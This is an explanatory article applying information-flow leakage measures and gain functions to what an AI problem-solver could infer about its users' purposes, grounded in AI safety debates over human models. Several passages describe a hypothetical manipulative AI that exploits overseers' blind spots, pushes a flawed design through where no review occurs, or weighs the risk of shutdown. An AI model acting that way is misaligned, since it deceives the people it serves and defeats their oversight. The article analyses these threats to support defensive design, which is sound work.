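# Gain functions for measuring what an AI solver could do with knowledge of its user's goals

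## What a technical question can tell a solver about the person asking

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a system's visible behaviour. The secret is usually something like a password or a vote, but the same mathematics applies to a newer case, an AI system (here called a *solver*) that receives problems in a restricted technical domain, such as engineering or mathematics, and returns solutions. Users may never tell the solver what they want a solution for, but the way they state the problem can reveal some of that. How much this matters depends on what the solver could do with the knowledge. The field represents this with a gain function, a table of what each guess or action is worth to the observer.

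The case comes from a disagreement among AI safety researchers about how much an advanced AI system should know about people. Some want it to know very little, while others think this would make it harder to supervise and not much use for many tasks. Both sides accept that even a technical task contains some information about the people behind it.

### The case for solvers without models of people

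In much AI safety research, the system uses people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval to build a model of what they want. In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave several reasons to be cautious about this. They separate what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge a result, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A human model, in their sense, captures the procedures, so an AI system that optimises hard against it may satisfy those procedures without producing what people would want on reflection.

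Their main example is a transit network for a new city. Engineers run an AI system in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time it returns a plausible design with metrics and arguments in its favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether to run it on the real city next depends a good deal on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, the fact that a design looks good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If it does, the system may have found a design that suits the engineers' judgement better than it suits the city, and the engineers have only that same judgement to check it with. They have lost what the essay calls an independent audit. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the outputs and the auditors' judgement has gone up. The essay compares this to a student who revises from past tests instead of the material, and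 whose mark becomes weaker evidence that they know the subject as it climbs.

Leaving out human models does not fully restore the audit. Engineers who reject a flawed design will change the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but expect the pressure to be weaker, because it acts between versions of the system rather than within each run.

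The essay also discusses the risk of manipulation. An AI system with a good psychological model of its overseers could infer which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. The essay argues that a design that models people accurately is close to one that uses the model to manipulate them, so an ordinary programming error could do more damage. As a toy case, suppose a programmer gets the sign of the system's objective wrong. If the objective concerned abstract puzzles, the system would just be bad at puzzles, but if it concerned human preferences, the system would work against them.

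*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such design, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it considers nothing outside those problems. A model that has never learned about human behaviour should be much less able to trick people, and Hubinger thinks it could still pay for itself many times over through, for example, protein folding or nanotechnology.

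Hubinger also sees serious gaps in the design. A model that considers only the contents of its sandbox could still create other models that consider the world outside it. And STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. He fears that it could therefore give the world the technology to build more powerful AI without any better idea of how to control it.

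*Thoughts on Human Models* predicts that systems fitted to human approval will drift towards what looks good. The more recent *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar problem in frontier systems, which developers tune to human preferences in the final stages of training and which tend to be more sycophantic than truthful. But it proposes a different remedy, which is to build a system that is not given goals. One component generates causal theories to explain the world, and another answers questions from those theories. The system's safety does not depend on keeping it ignorant of people.

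### The case against: oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, has argued the other side, partly in direct debate with Garrabrant. His main objection concerns oversight. People can judge an AI system by its results alone, or they can also judge the reasoning behind them. Feedback on reasoning can catch a system that gets good results in a dangerous way. But people have no standard of good reasoning that is independent of humans, so a system that receives this feedback will learn a good deal about the people who give it. Garrabrant agrees with that much. Shah concludes that a ban on human models would also rule out a form of oversight that could greatly improve safety, in exchange for an approach he thinks unlikely to work.

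Shah thinks the task matters more than the source of the feedback. He suggested that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information that a system doing physics holds about people by ten, though he said he had made that number up. For a system doing sales or marketing, it might add 1%, because that work already requires so much knowledge of people. He would therefore steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales, while putting most safety research into better oversight.

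His confidence in human-free systems also falls as their capability rises. A system somewhat smarter than people may well be unable to betray them, because a successful betrayal requires a model of the people it deceives. A far smarter system with goals of its own would seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the world, including the people in it, and it might learn quickly.

By the time of this debate, two years after the essay, Garrabrant had come to rest his argument mainly on inspection. He thought that, with enough work, people might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of telling a system that models humans for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. He claimed that the human-free route has different kinds of risks from the oversight route and that few researchers were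 looking at it, but not that it would probably succeed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on AI to do part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems. This might reduce what the overseen system learns about any particular person, although the AI overseers presumably still get their standards from people.

Neither argument is conclusive, and neither rests on experiments. More important for a solver is Kumar and Garrabrant's concession in the original essay that even a task that seems unrelated to people reveals something about the human motives behind it. The transit problem is an obvious case, since its specification has to describe a system for people to use. Less obviously, puzzles also carry information about whoever designed them, especially if the designer tuned them to stand in for a more human problem. So even if developers managed to train a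 solver only on science and mathematics, it would start receiving evidence about people with its first query.

A user can't get an answer without revealing some of this information. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) gives the example of a password checker, which must always reveal whether the password a user typed was correct. A user with a technical problem is in a similar position, because the problem has to reach the solver in some form. But the user, or whoever runs the solver, can choose that form.

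### Secret, prior, channel and posterior

Comparing forms requires a way to describe what the solver learns from each. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) summarises the standard framework. A system takes in a secret and produces an observable output. An observer starts with some knowledge of the secret, sees the output and revises that knowledge using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The literature calls the observer an attacker or adversary. Here the observer is the solver, and the mathematics does not require it to be hostile.

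The **secret** is what the observer does not know for certain. For a solver, it is the user's *purpose*, meaning what the user wants the solution for.

The **prior** is the set of probabilities that the observer gives to the possible secrets before it sees any output. It can come from knowledge of the population the user belongs to. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that a young person is likely to be at a popular bar on a Saturday night. A solver might similarly know roughly what share of its users are students. The prior has a large effect on how exposed a secret is. Alvim and colleagues point out that short passwords are weak because people are so likely to choose each of them, and that adding a thousand zeroes to the front of every password would make passwords longer without necessarily making them more secure.

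The **channel** is a table that gives, for each secret, the probability of each output the observer might see. Each row adds up to 1. For a solver, the outputs are queries, and each *query format* (a rule for how users put problems to the solver) corresponds to one channel. Alvim and colleagues make the usual assumption that the observer knows the channel. This is cautious for a solver, since it assumes the solver knows how students and engineers typically phrase their questions.

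The observer can combine the prior and the channel into a **joint table**, which gives the probability of each pair of secret and output. Each entry is the secret's prior probability multiplied by the channel's probability of that output given that secret. Dividing the entries in an output's column by the column's total gives the **posterior**, the observer's probabilities for each secret after seeing that output.

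In this framework, the wording of an output matters only through its correlation with the secret. Gaboardi and Stoughton's course slides, *Quantitative Information Flow*, reproduce a textbook example in which a malicious program has access to a patient's medical record. The program prints the patient's home state as "Florida" if the patient has diabetes and as "FL" if not. A casual reader sees only an address, but anyone who knows how the program works can infer the diagnosis. A query can likewise reveal its purpose through its length or the presence of a tolerance, even if it never mentions that purpose. The textbook assumes that the observer has unlimited computing power and so never misses an inference because it takes too much work, whereas a real solver might miss some.

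### The running example: one solver and two query formats

Suppose a solver answers structural engineering questions, and each user wants the solution for a classroom exercise, a product that engineers will review, or a design that someone will build without review. A query is either "bare", giving only the figures the calculation needs, or "detailed", adding the surrounding specification. The solver's operator is choosing between two query formats, A and B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

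| Purpose | Prior | Chance of "bare" in format A | Chance of "bare" in format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Design built without review | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The remaining probability is the chance of a "detailed" query. In format A, for example, that chance is 0.3 for a classroom exercise and 0.9 for a design built without review.

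Such figures could plausibly occur. Format A might be an empty text box, where people who intend to build something with nobody to check it have the most reason to include every detail, and students the least. Format B might be a form with a space for attaching a specification. Product engineers usually have one and attach it, students almost never do, and people who work without review do about half the time.

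Now let a detailed query arrive in format A. How likely is it that the user will build the design without review? Picture 1,000 queries. On average 600 come from classrooms, and 180 of those are detailed. Another 300 concern products that engineers will review, and 150 of those are detailed. The remaining 100 concern designs that will go ahead without review, and 90 of those are detailed. That makes 420 detailed queries, of which 90 have the purpose in question, or about 21%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in probabilities:

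P(no review | detailed) = P(no review) × P(detailed | no review) ÷ P(detailed) = 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.214

A single query, with no mention of review anywhere in it, has more than doubled the probability that nobody will check the answer.

The joint table for format A contains all the products that this calculation uses, along with those for a bare query.

| Format A, joint probabilities | Bare | Detailed | Total |
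|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Design built without review | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Format B changes how the users' queries divide between the columns, but the row totals stay the same because the users are the same.

| Format B, joint probabilities | Bare | Detailed | Total |
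|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Design built without review | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the four posteriors, here to three decimal places (rounding takes the last column to 1.001).

| Purpose | Prior | A, after "bare" | A, after "detailed" | B, after "bare" | B, after "detailed" |
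|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 0.6 | 0.724 | 0.429 | 0.871 | 0.158 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0.3 | 0.259 | 0.357 | 0.048 | 0.711 |
| Design built without review | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.132 |

What the solver learns from a query depends on the format. In format A, a classroom exercise remains the most likely purpose after either query, but the probability of a design built without review drops to 0.017 or rises to 0.214, depending on the query. In format B, that probability stays fairly close to 0.1 after either query. The probabilities of the other two purposes change a lot, and a detailed query makes a product under review clearly the most likely.

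If a solver only had to name the user's purpose, the most likely candidate would matter most. The bottom row would matter far more to the manipulative system that Kumar and Garrabrant fear, which looks for a time when a bad answer would go unnoticed. Which format gives the solver more usable information?

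## The two standard measures: bits of information and the chance of one correct guess

Whether format A or format B gives the solver more information depends on the measure, and security researchers mostly use two. *Shannon leakage* is the average fall in the observer's uncertainty, in bits. *Min-entropy leakage* reflects how much the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try rises. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over their merits, and opinion seems to have shifted. When Geoffrey Smith (2009) proposed min-entropy leakage in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, he described Shannon leakage as the emerging consensus. *Quantitative security* (2025), a lecture for a security course at Aarhus University, describes min-entropy as the emerging consensus.

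### Uncertainty in bits

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy. If a secret X has possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is the sum over all the values of

p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a secret the observer already knows has an entropy of 0. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) gives a common interpretation of entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer must ask to learn the secret.

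In the running example the three purposes have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the solver starts with

H(X) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.295 bits

If the solver could question the user, it would do best to ask first whether this is a classroom exercise and, if not, whether engineers will review the product. Six users in ten would need one question and the rest two, for an average of 1.4. The entropy is slightly lower because it is the average per user that the solver would approach if each question could cover many users at once.

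Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is the entropy before the query minus the average entropy after it:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here Y is the query, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X after seeing the query, weighted by how often each query arrives. In format A, 58% of queries are bare and 42% are detailed, so the average is 0.58 × 0.943 + 0.42 × 1.531 ≈ 1.190 bits.

| Entropy of the purpose, in bits | Format A | Format B |
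|---|---|---|
| Before the query | 1.295 | 1.295 |
| After a bare query | 0.943 | 0.678 |
| After a detailed query | 1.531 | 1.156 |
| Average after the query | 1.190 | 0.860 |
| Shannon leakage (from unrounded figures) | 0.106 | 0.436 |

By this measure, format B leaks about four times as much as format A. After a detailed query in format A, the solver is less certain of the purpose than it was at the start, because the query is evidence against the initially most likely purpose and brings the probabilities of the three purposes closer together. A single query can raise the entropy in this way, but the average entropy over all queries never exceeds the starting entropy.

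### The case for counting bits

Shannon leakage is zero only if the query and the purpose are statistically independent. Any dependence between them increases the leakage, whichever purposes are involved.

Mutual information suits *Thoughts on Human Models*, which uses it to state its arguments about bugs and audits. The less information a system's knowledge shares with human preferences, the less its faulty behaviour can depend on them. Kumar and Garrabrant don't calculate the amount of information in either argument, because they only need to say whether it rises or falls. They also can't predict what form an error will take, so it makes sense for them to use a measure that covers every kind of dependence.

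Bits also add up over a series of queries. For two queries, the *chain rule* is

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

The last term is what the second query reveals to a solver that has already seen the first. Suppose a user of format A sends two queries about the same project, and only the purpose connects their wording. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, model repeated observations like these as independent channels that share one secret input. The first query leaks 0.106 bits and the second adds 0.092, for a total of 0.198. The second adds less because part of what it reveals is already known. Under this assumption, multiplying the leakage of one query by the number of queries gives an upper limit on the total, and usually an overestimate.

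The same accounting gives a minimum number of queries. An observer who needs 10 bits and gets at most half a bit from each query needs at least 20 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, looked for this kind of relationship in seven language models. Their setting reverses the solver's, because an outsider sends the queries and the model's replies leak the information. They estimated the bits leaked by each reply and counted the queries the outsider needed to succeed. The number of queries fell in inverse proportion to the bits leaked, so twice the leakage meant about half the queries. Exact inverse proportion would give a slope of −1 on a log-log plot, and the slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97.

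That result held only for observers who chose each query based on earlier replies. When observers did not adapt their queries, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and they needed far more queries. A solver that cannot ask its own questions takes whatever queries its users send, so it may be closer to this second group. For such a solver, the bits per query would still limit how fast it could learn about a user, but they might not predict well how fast it actually learns.

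A theorem by Nakamura, cited in Malacaria's *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011), also provides a mathematical argument for entropy in particular. It concerns deterministic systems, in which a given secret always produces the same output. Such a system sorts the secrets into groups whose members the observer cannot tell apart. Suppose a score for these groupings depends only on the probabilities of the groups, varies continuously with them, and never falls when a system splits a group further. Suppose also that scores for independent observations add up, and that the joint score for two overlapping observations does not count the overlap twice. Nakamura proved that, apart from the choice of unit, entropy is the only score that meets these conditions and some minor technical ones.

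Finally, entropy can be used to bound the average number of guesses an observer still needs. If a program reveals the last 5 bits of a 32-bit secret whose values are all equally likely, 27 bits of uncertainty remain. A known inequality, which Smith reviews, guarantees that an observer who tries one value after another will need at least about 34 million guesses on average. This is fairly close to the true average of about 67 million.

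### Smith's objection

An observer may need a huge number of guesses on average and still have a good chance of being right the first time. Smith's argument rests on two programs that show how large this difference can be. The programs work on secrets of various lengths, but this example uses 64 bits, again with every value equally likely. The first program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits.

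| | Prints the whole secret one time in eight | Always prints the last nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | about 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Shannon uncertainty that remains | about 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of one correct guess afterwards | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

By Shannon's measure, the second program leaks slightly more, but its observer still has practically no chance of guessing the secret. An observer of the first program learns the whole secret one time in eight. The first program scores low because Shannon's measure is an average. The program reveals all 64 bits an eighth of the time, which contributes 8 bits to the average, and almost nothing the rest of the time.

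Fano's inequality uses the remaining uncertainty to give a lower bound on the chance of a wrong guess, but the bound can be loose. For the 32-bit program above, it guarantees only that the observer's first guess will be wrong at least 81% of the time, while the true rate is more than 99.999999%. The inequality can't be improved much in general, because the first program of Smith's pair comes close to the bound. For that program with a 64-bit secret, the inequality gives an error rate of at least about 86%, and the true rate is 87.5%.

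Something similar could happen with a solver if the list of purposes were much longer than the three in the running example. In one query format, one user in eight might paste in the entire project plan while the others reveal almost nothing. That format could have lower Shannon leakage than one in which every query reveals the user's general field. An operator who compared the formats only by bits leaked would then choose the first, which completely exposes an eighth of the users.

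*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) traces the problem to the original purpose of mutual information. Shannon studied how to send messages over noisy lines, and his coding theorem applies in the limit of many uses of a channel. An average is appropriate there, but less so for an observer who sees only one output or a handful. In a 1956 note quoted in Aarhus University's lecture, Shannon himself wrote that information theory was no panacea for communications engineers, let alone for anyone else.

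Smith's alternative was to start from the threat. He defined the *vulnerability* of a secret as the probability of its most likely value, which is the chance that an observer who makes the best guess will be right:

V(X) = the largest p(x)

After the observer has seen an output, the best guess may be different. The vulnerability then is the average chance of success over all the outputs. It is easy to calculate from the joint table, by taking the largest entry in each column and adding these up. Min-entropy leakage compares the two:

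min-entropy leakage = log₂(V(X|Y) ÷ V(X))

The logarithm puts the result in bits, so a leakage of 1 bit means the chance of a correct guess has doubled. The name comes from *min-entropy*, log₂(1/V), which equals Shannon entropy when all values are equally likely and is lower otherwise. Smith acknowledges that one guess may seem a narrow test. But he points out that m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so if a practical number of guesses poses a serious threat, one guess must already have a significant chance of success.

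The definition averages the chances of success and then takes the logarithm. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique explain that averaging the min-entropies instead, as Shannon does with entropies, can make leakage negative. This happens with Format A. Its min-entropy is 0.737 bits before the query. Afterwards it is 0.466 bits if the query is bare and 1.222 if it is detailed, which averages 0.783. By that calculation the solver would have lost 0.047 bits by reading the query, although it could ignore the query and be no worse off.

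### Both measures on the running example

Before any query, the solver's best guess is a classroom exercise, which is right with probability 0.60. In format A, the largest entries in the two columns of the joint table are 0.42 and 0.18, both for classroom exercises. They add up to 0.60, so seeing the query doesn't improve the chance of a correct guess. In format B, the largest entries are 0.54 for a classroom exercise after a bare query and 0.27 for a product under review after a detailed one. They add up to 0.81, so the chance grows by a factor of 1.35, and log₂ 1.35 is about 0.433.

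| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 0.106 bits | 0.436 bits |
| Chance of one correct guess before the query | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of one correct guess after the query | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 bits | 0.433 bits |

The two figures for format B are nearly equal only by coincidence. If the three purposes were equally likely, its Shannon leakage would be 0.354 bits and its min-entropy leakage 0.848 bits.

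The zero for format A matters more. Either query in that format considerably changes the probability of a design built without review, but not the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* points out that this measure essentially ignores what an observer learns about the less likely secrets. Someone who shared Kumar and Garrabrant's worries would have good reason to dislike the measure, because it can be zero even when the system has learned something about people.

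Min-entropy leakage also lacks a chain rule like Shannon's, which makes the zero even more misleading. An operator who measures zero leakage from one query can't conclude that a thousand queries are safe. Suppose the user of format A sends two queries about one project. If both are detailed, the most likely purpose becomes a design built without review, with a probability of 0.386, and the solver would change its guess. Over all possible pairs of queries, the solver's chance of being right is 0.627. Each query alone has zero min-entropy leakage, but the pair leaks 0.064 bits.

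Smith recognized this weakness himself and illustrated it with two ways to test a password. One checks whether a guess is correct, and the other checks whether the password is larger than the guess. For a 32-bit password, with every value equally likely, each test has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit because it doubles the chance of a correct guess, though that chance remains tiny. But 32 well-chosen size comparisons are enough to find the password, whereas 32 checks of single guesses will usually all fail and rule out only 32 values. Shannon leakage distinguishes the tests after a single use. A comparison that splits the values in half leaks 1 bit, while checking a single guess leaks less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

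### Do the measures order systems differently?

An operator often needs only to know which of two formats is worse, and the exact amounts may not matter. Malacaria argues that for this kind of question the two measures are consistent. He compares deterministic programs by how finely they sort the secrets into groups. One program *refines* another if it separates every pair of secrets that the other separates, and possibly more. He shows that the following statements about two programs are equivalent, and credits part of the result to Yasuoka and Terauchi:

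- The second program refines the first.
- The second has at least as much Shannon leakage as the first, whatever the prior.
- The second gives at least as high a chance of one correct guess as the first, whatever the prior.

The same equivalence holds for the average number of guesses an observer needs.

The proof is fairly simple. If one program refines another, its observer can tell apart all the secrets that the other observer can, and so does at least as well by any of these measures. If it does not, there are secrets that its observer cannot tell apart but the other observer can. Under a prior that puts all the probability on those secrets, the first observer learns nothing and the other learns something, so the other gains more bits of information and has a better chance of guessing correctly.

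The theorem does not rank Smith's two programs, because neither refines the other, and his comparison depends on all secrets being equally likely. Malacaria picks a different prior, under which the secret is never divisible by 8. The first program then always prints 1 and reveals nothing, so an observer of the second has the better chance of a correct guess. Malacaria grants that such a prior may look pathological, but he thinks an analysis of a program's code should not depend on the prior, which is not part of the code.

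This reply gives a solver's operator only limited reason to use bits. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and people with the same purpose can phrase their queries differently. It also guarantees that the measures agree only where one system is at least as bad as another for every possible prior. For any other pair, the operator needs a prior, and has one because it knows something about its users. Smith's pair is still a case where, under an ordinary prior, bits give the wrong answer about the chance of one correct guess.

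Malacaria is right, however, that the prior can determine which format leaks more. The running example shows this even though its formats are not deterministic. Suppose that half the users have classroom exercises and the other half have designs they will build without review. Format A now leaks 0.296 bits by Shannon's measure and format B leaks 0.147. The chance of one correct guess, which starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 under A and 0.7 under B. Both measures now rank A as leaking more, the reverse of their original ranking, although the formats have not changed. An operator who chose format A because it looked safer with the original mix of users would have to reconsider if the mix changed to this one.

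Malacaria also treats the measures as different facts about the same event, which seems reasonable. In his example, a secret has four equally likely values, and a program reveals only whether the secret is the first of them. An observer's chance of guessing correctly doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, the average number of guesses needed falls from 2.5 to 1.75, and the Shannon leakage is 0.81 bits. Which figure matters depends on what the observer is trying to do.

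### The aim behind each measure

Smith met the same problem when he compared the first program of his pair with one that reveals everything except the last three bits of the secret. Their min-entropy leakage is almost identical, at about 61 bits for a 64-bit secret. The new program never reveals the whole secret but always narrows it down to eight values. If the observer can guess several times, the new program is clearly worse. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that sometimes prints the whole secret might be worse, because its observer knows when it has the answer and can avoid guessing the rest of the time. Smith concluded that one number could not precisely measure such a range of threats, though he still thought the chance of one correct guess was basic enough to be a useful foundation.

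Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Smith and colleagues (2014) later wrote in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the one-guess measure is not appropriate in all situations. They treat both it and Shannon leakage as special cases of g-leakage, a more general measure that uses gain functions.

Both special cases assume a particular aim for the solver. Min-entropy leakage fits a solver that gets one guess at the purpose and no credit for a near miss. Shannon leakage fits a solver that must identify the purpose exactly, using as few yes-or-no questions as possible. Neither takes account of what the purpose is, so correctly identifying a homework exercise counts as much as identifying a design that nobody will check. Malacaria notes similarly that a coin toss and a presidential election between two candidates both carry at most 1 bit, however different their consequences.

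## Gain functions: scoring each guess by what it is worth

Smith helped to generalise the one-guess measure three years after he proposed it. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) ask the analyst to write down what each possible guess is worth to the observer, and they calculate leakage from those values. The paper won a test-of-time award at a computer security conference in 2024, as Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024) note in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*.

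### From a payoff table to a leakage figure

The observer picks a guess w from a set W. The gain function g(w, x) is the observer's payoff from choosing w when the secret is x. In the original version, W is finite and payoffs range from 0 for a worthless guess to 1 for an ideal one. A guess can name the whole secret, part of it, a property of it, or several candidates at once.

Before seeing any output, the observer works out the expected payoff of every guess and takes the best. The result is the *prior g-vulnerability*:

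V_g(X) = the largest value, over all w in W, of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x)

After seeing an output the observer can choose again, and may choose differently for each output. The *posterior g-vulnerability* adds up the best results, using the joint probabilities p(x, y):

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y (the largest value, over all w in W, of Σₓ p(x, y) g(w, x))

The *g-leakage* compares the two. Its original, multiplicative form is log₂(V_g(X|Y) ÷ V_g(X)), and the additive form is V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X).

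Suppose the solver in the running example may name the user's purpose or decline to guess. A correct guess is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.5.

| Guess | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Design built without review | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

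With the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, guessing a classroom exercise has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60. Declining is worth 0.50 and the other guesses are worth less, so the prior g-vulnerability is 0.60. Replacing the prior in this sum with each column of format A's joint table gives the contribution of each guess after each query.

| Guess | Before the query | A, "bare" | A, "detailed" |
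|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Design built without review | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No guess | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The best entries after the query are 0.42 and 0.21, which sum to 0.63. Format A therefore has an additive leakage of 0.03 and a multiplicative leakage of log₂(0.63 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.070 bits. Its leakage was zero under the one-guess measure. The solver now gains something because a detailed query shows that its usual guess has become too risky. In format B, declining is never the better choice, so the posterior figure is 0.81, as it was with one compulsory guess.

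### One password out of a thousand

The 2012 paper gives the example of a database that holds a ten-bit password for each of 1,000 users, with every combination equally likely. A program picks a user at random and prints that user's number and password. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) compares three observers who see this output.

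| What the observer wants to guess | Chance before | Chance after | Multiplicative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every password in the database | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 10 bits |
| The password of one particular user | 0.098% | 0.198% | 1.016 bits |
| The password of any user at all | 2⁻¹⁰ (0.098%) | 1 | 10 bits |

An observer who wants a particular user's password will see the program print it one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, the observer still has to guess among 1,024 possibilities. The observer's chance of getting the password is therefore 1/1000 + 999/1000 × 1/1024, about twice the original 1/1024.

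Smith's measure can describe that observer and one who wants the whole database, because each is trying to guess a definite secret. It can't describe an observer who would be satisfied with any user's password. A gain function can do this by making each guess a pair (u, p), meaning "user u has password p", which scores 1 if true and 0 otherwise. There are about a million such pairs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible databases.

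This observer is now certain to succeed, while someone who wants every password is almost as helpless as before. Yet the leakage is 10 bits for both. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues distinguish the two cases by comparing the leakage with the total there was to learn, which is 10 bits in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

A solver with many users could resemble the observer who will take any password. If it were trying to get a flawed design built for any one of them, analyzing what it knew about one named user would miss most of the danger, as would analyzing its chance of classifying every user correctly.

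### Two programs that both leak 61 bits

By Smith's measure, the program that prints a whole 64-bit secret one time in eight leaks as much as the one that always prints all but the last three bits. Smith had described the difference between them in words, and Chatzikokolakis and colleagues express it with two gain functions. The first allows three guesses, so W consists of all sets of three values, and a set earns 1 if it contains the secret. The second, g_tiger, penalises wrong guesses. The payoffs from the running example (1 for a correct guess, 0.5 for not guessing, 0 for a wrong guess) will serve as a simple version of it.

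| | Whole secret, one time in eight | All but the last three bits |
|---|---|---|
| One guess: chance of success afterwards | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| One guess: leakage | 61 bits | 61 bits |
| Three guesses: chance of success afterwards | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Three guesses: leakage | 59.4 bits | 61 bits |
| Penalty: expected payoff before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty: expected payoff afterwards | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Penalty: leakage | 0.17 bits | 0 bits |

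Allowing three guesses instead of one lowers the leakage of the program that sometimes prints the whole secret, because the extra guesses triple the tiny chance of success before the output is seen but barely change the chance afterwards.

The penalty reverses the order. An observer who faces eight equally likely values would guess wrong seven times in eight, so declining is the better choice, just as it was before the program ran. With the penalty, therefore, only the program that sometimes prints the whole secret leaks anything.

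An operator might face the same choice between a query format that occasionally reveals everything about the user's goals and one that always reveals a good deal about them. A solver that risks being shut down for acting on a wrong guess would gain more from the first format.

### When leakage is zero

The three-bit program leaks nothing under the penalty, even though it reveals 61 of the secret's 64 bits. Format A leaks nothing under the one-guess measure, even though each query changes the solver's probabilities. Both results follow from a general theorem that g-leakage is zero exactly when a single choice is best whatever the observer sees.

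Let w* be the best choice before seeing any output. An observer who always chose w* would get the prior g-vulnerability on average, so making the best choice for each output cannot do worse, and leakage is never negative. The improvement is a sum over the outputs, with each output contributing the gap between the best payoff for that output and the payoff of w*. No gap is negative, so the sum is zero only if w* is among the best choices for every output. Conversely, if some choice is best for every output, the observer can choose it in advance and lose nothing by ignoring the output.

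That choice is to decline for the three-bit program, and to guess a classroom exercise for format A with one compulsory guess. If the solver is allowed to decline, declining scores best after detailed queries, and the leakage is then positive.

A medical example in the 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues shows that a test can be informative even when its min-entropy leakage is zero. One person in 125 has a cancer. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 7% of those who do not. After a positive result, the probability of cancer rises from 0.8% to about 9.4%, but "no cancer" is still the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. If a correct guess of "cancer" is instead worth 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" only 1/124, both guesses have an expected payoff of 0.008 before the test. After the test, the best guess matches the result, the expected payoff is 0.01464,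 and the leakage is log₂ 1.83, or about 0.87 bits.

A cancer test can be informative even if most people who test positive are healthy. Unreviewed designs are also rare, but they matter a great deal to a solver that aims to get a bad answer through unnoticed. From a zero under one gain function, the operator can conclude only that a solver with that particular aim might as well not have read the query.

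### Where the two standard measures fit in

Min-entropy leakage comes from the simplest gain function, the *identity* function. W is the list of secrets, and g(w, x) is 1 if w = x and 0 otherwise. The sum Σₓ p(x) g(w, x) therefore reduces to p(w), and the best guess has an expected gain equal to the largest p(x), which is Smith's vulnerability. Adding up the largest entry in each column of the joint table gives his posterior vulnerability. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability.

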